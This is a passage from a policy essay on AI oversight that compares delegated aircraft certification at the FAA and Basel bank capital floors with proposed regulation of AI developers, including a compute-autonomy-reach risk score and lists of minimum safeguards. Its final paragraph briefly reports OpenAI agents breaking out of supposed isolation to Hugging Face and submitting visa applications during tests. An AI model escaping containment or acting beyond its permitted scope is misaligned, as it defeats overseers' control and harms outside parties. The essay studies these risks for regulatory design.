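American aviation shows how quickly a regulator can withdraw self-assessment after a disaster if it already has the power. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) lets manufacturers' employees do much of its certification work. Two crashes of Boeing's 737 MAX, in October 2018 and March 2019, killed 346 people, and investigators criticised how Boeing and the FAA had assessed one of the aircraft's flight-control systems.

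In November 2019, the FAA stopped letting Boeing issue the airworthiness certificate that each new 737 MAX needs before delivery, and the agency's own inspectors took over the job. In 2022, the FAA did the same for the 787 because of production defects. Neither decision required a new law. Congress separately tightened the rules on delegating design work in 2020, partly by requiring the FAA to review manufacturers' assumptions about how pilots would react before delegating certain decisions on critical systems.

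In September 2025, the FAA began to hand part of the task back to Boeing, with the company and the agency issuing the certificates for both aircraft in alternate weeks. This was less than two years after a panel blew out of a 737 MAX in flight. Earlier in 2025, the FAA had also renewed Boeing's general authority to do certification work for another three years.

The FAA had advantages that an AI regulator lacks. It was dealing with one company, employed inspectors, and could compare each aircraft with an approved design. It also took back the part of the work that was easiest to check. An inspector can see whether an aircraft matches its design, but judging whether a new design is safe takes specialists, many of whom work for the manufacturer. Boeing therefore kept a large role in certifying designs.

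An AI regulator would find it easier to check whether a developer ran the tests it promised, protected its model from theft and released the version it had tested. It could take over these checks long before it could judge whether a model was safe. This would be worthwhile, but the developer would still make the most important judgement, which is whether its model is safe.

Alternating weeks could also produce evidence. If Boeing's inspectors found far fewer defects than the FAA's on the same production line, the agency would have reason to suspect them of leniency. Behn and colleagues made a similar comparison among German banks, but they could do so only because supervisors had happened to approve the banks' models in stages. An AI regulator could set up such a comparison deliberately by choosing at random which of a developer's safety tests an outside team should repeat. The regulator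 would then learn how far to trust the tests that the team had not repeated.

### What would an output floor for AI look like?

Several writers have compared AI oversight with bank regulation. AI Frontiers' *AI Risk Management Can Learn a Lot From Other Industries* argues that developers are inventing their own methods when they should be learning from established ones. Touzet and colleagues find that regulators or operators in finance, nuclear power, aviation, cybersecurity and submarines combine risk estimates with fixed requirements that apply whatever the estimates are. They recommend the same for AI, but warn that nobody yet understands how AI models work internally well enough to guarantee much about their behaviour.

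*On the use of artificial intelligence in financial regulations* (2023), which is about AI within the financial system, reports that before the 2008 crisis, banks that later failed had capital figures that gave no sign of trouble. Authorities have since moved away from internal models towards simple buffers. The paper advises authorities to watch for AI that makes it easier to optimise against a regulator's model.

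Mehta's comparison is the most detailed. It matches six parts of Basel III with possible equivalents for AI, including stricter requirements for the most important developers and safeguards that tighten when capabilities advance quickly. In place of risk-weighted assets, Mehta proposes a score for the damage a misaligned model could do:

score = effective training compute × autonomy × reach

Effective compute measures the computing power behind the model. Autonomy and reach are numbers between 0 and 1 that reflect how independently the model can act and how many people and systems it can affect. A model in a sealed test environment has almost no reach, so its score would be close to zero however capable it was. Mehta therefore sets a small minimum for the reach of any sufficiently capable model.

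In banking terms this is an input floor, whereas an output floor would set a minimum for the final score. The table compares the two for a model with 100 units of compute, using a minimum reach of 0.1 for the input floor and a minimum score of 20 percent of compute for the output floor. All the numbers are invented, and the output floor is an illustrative extension of Mehta's formula.

| | Developer's own score | With a floor on reach | With a floor on the score |
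|---|---|---|---|
| Autonomy 0.5, reach 0.02 | 1 | 5 | 20 |
| Developer understates autonomy as 0.1 | 0.2 | 1 | 20 |
| Equally capable model built with 10 units of raw compute | 0.1 | 0.5 | 2 |

In the second row, the developer cuts its score by 80 percent by understating the model's autonomy. With the floor on reach, the score still falls by 80 percent, from 5 to 1. The floor on the total score stays at 20. This is the main argument for an output floor in banking, and it also applies to AI.

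The floor fails in the third row, where a developer with better training methods builds an equally capable model with a tenth of the computing power, and its floor drops from 20 to 2. Raw compute does not depend on the developer's judgement, as the floor requires, but it becomes a worse guide to danger as methods improve. Regulators could correct for this by using effective compute, as Mehta does, which allows for more efficient methods. But they would then need to know how much more efficient the methods were, and only the developer might know that, so the floor would partly depend on the developer again.

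The banks' complaint about safe mortgages applies here too, because a floor that protects against false claims of containment also reduces the reward for real containment. In the first row, the model's reach could rise twentyfold, from 0.02 to 0.4, before the developer's own score reached the floor of 20. Until then, the developer would face no stricter requirements for connecting the model to more of the outside world.

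Another difficulty is that Mehta's scale measures autonomy and reach relative to the most autonomous and most widely used systems so far. If a competitor released a system twice as autonomous as the previous leader, a model that scored 0.5 for autonomy would fall to 0.25 and its overall score would halve, although the model had not changed. Like the Basel Committee's comparisons with the median bank, Mehta's scale could miss a danger that grew at every developer at once, unless the compute figure rose enough to offset the lower scores.

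Even a perfect score would not determine which safeguards a developer needs. A bank's capital can absorb a loss from any source, but each safeguard addresses only certain risks. Strong protection against theft of a model does not stop the model from attacking another company, and a sealed test environment cannot be scaled to 72.5 percent as a capital requirement can. Mehta would translate scores into controls such as network isolation, limits on the tools a model may use and compulsory audits, but somebody would still have to decide which score required which control.

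A workable floor for AI would therefore probably be a list of minimum safeguards for each broad class of models, and developers could not make up for a missing safeguard by strengthening another. In that respect it would be closer to the Swedish minimum for mortgages than to the Basel floor. For example, the developer of any highly capable agent might have to isolate it from the internet during dangerous tests, record everything it does and have someone outside the project ready to stop it, even if the developer considered the agent harmless.

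The break-in at Hugging Face shows how such a list could fail. OpenAI's agents were supposed to be isolated, so the company might have met the first requirement on paper. The rule would have needed to require an outside team to try to break the isolation before the test began. It would also have needed to cover testing inside the company, because both the break-in and the visa applications happened during tests. Mehta points out that internal use is among the least regulated parts of AI development, although developers usually use their most capable models internally first. Of the three proposals in Congress, the SAFE AI Act addresses this most directly, by sending in government evaluators before a developer uses a new model internally.
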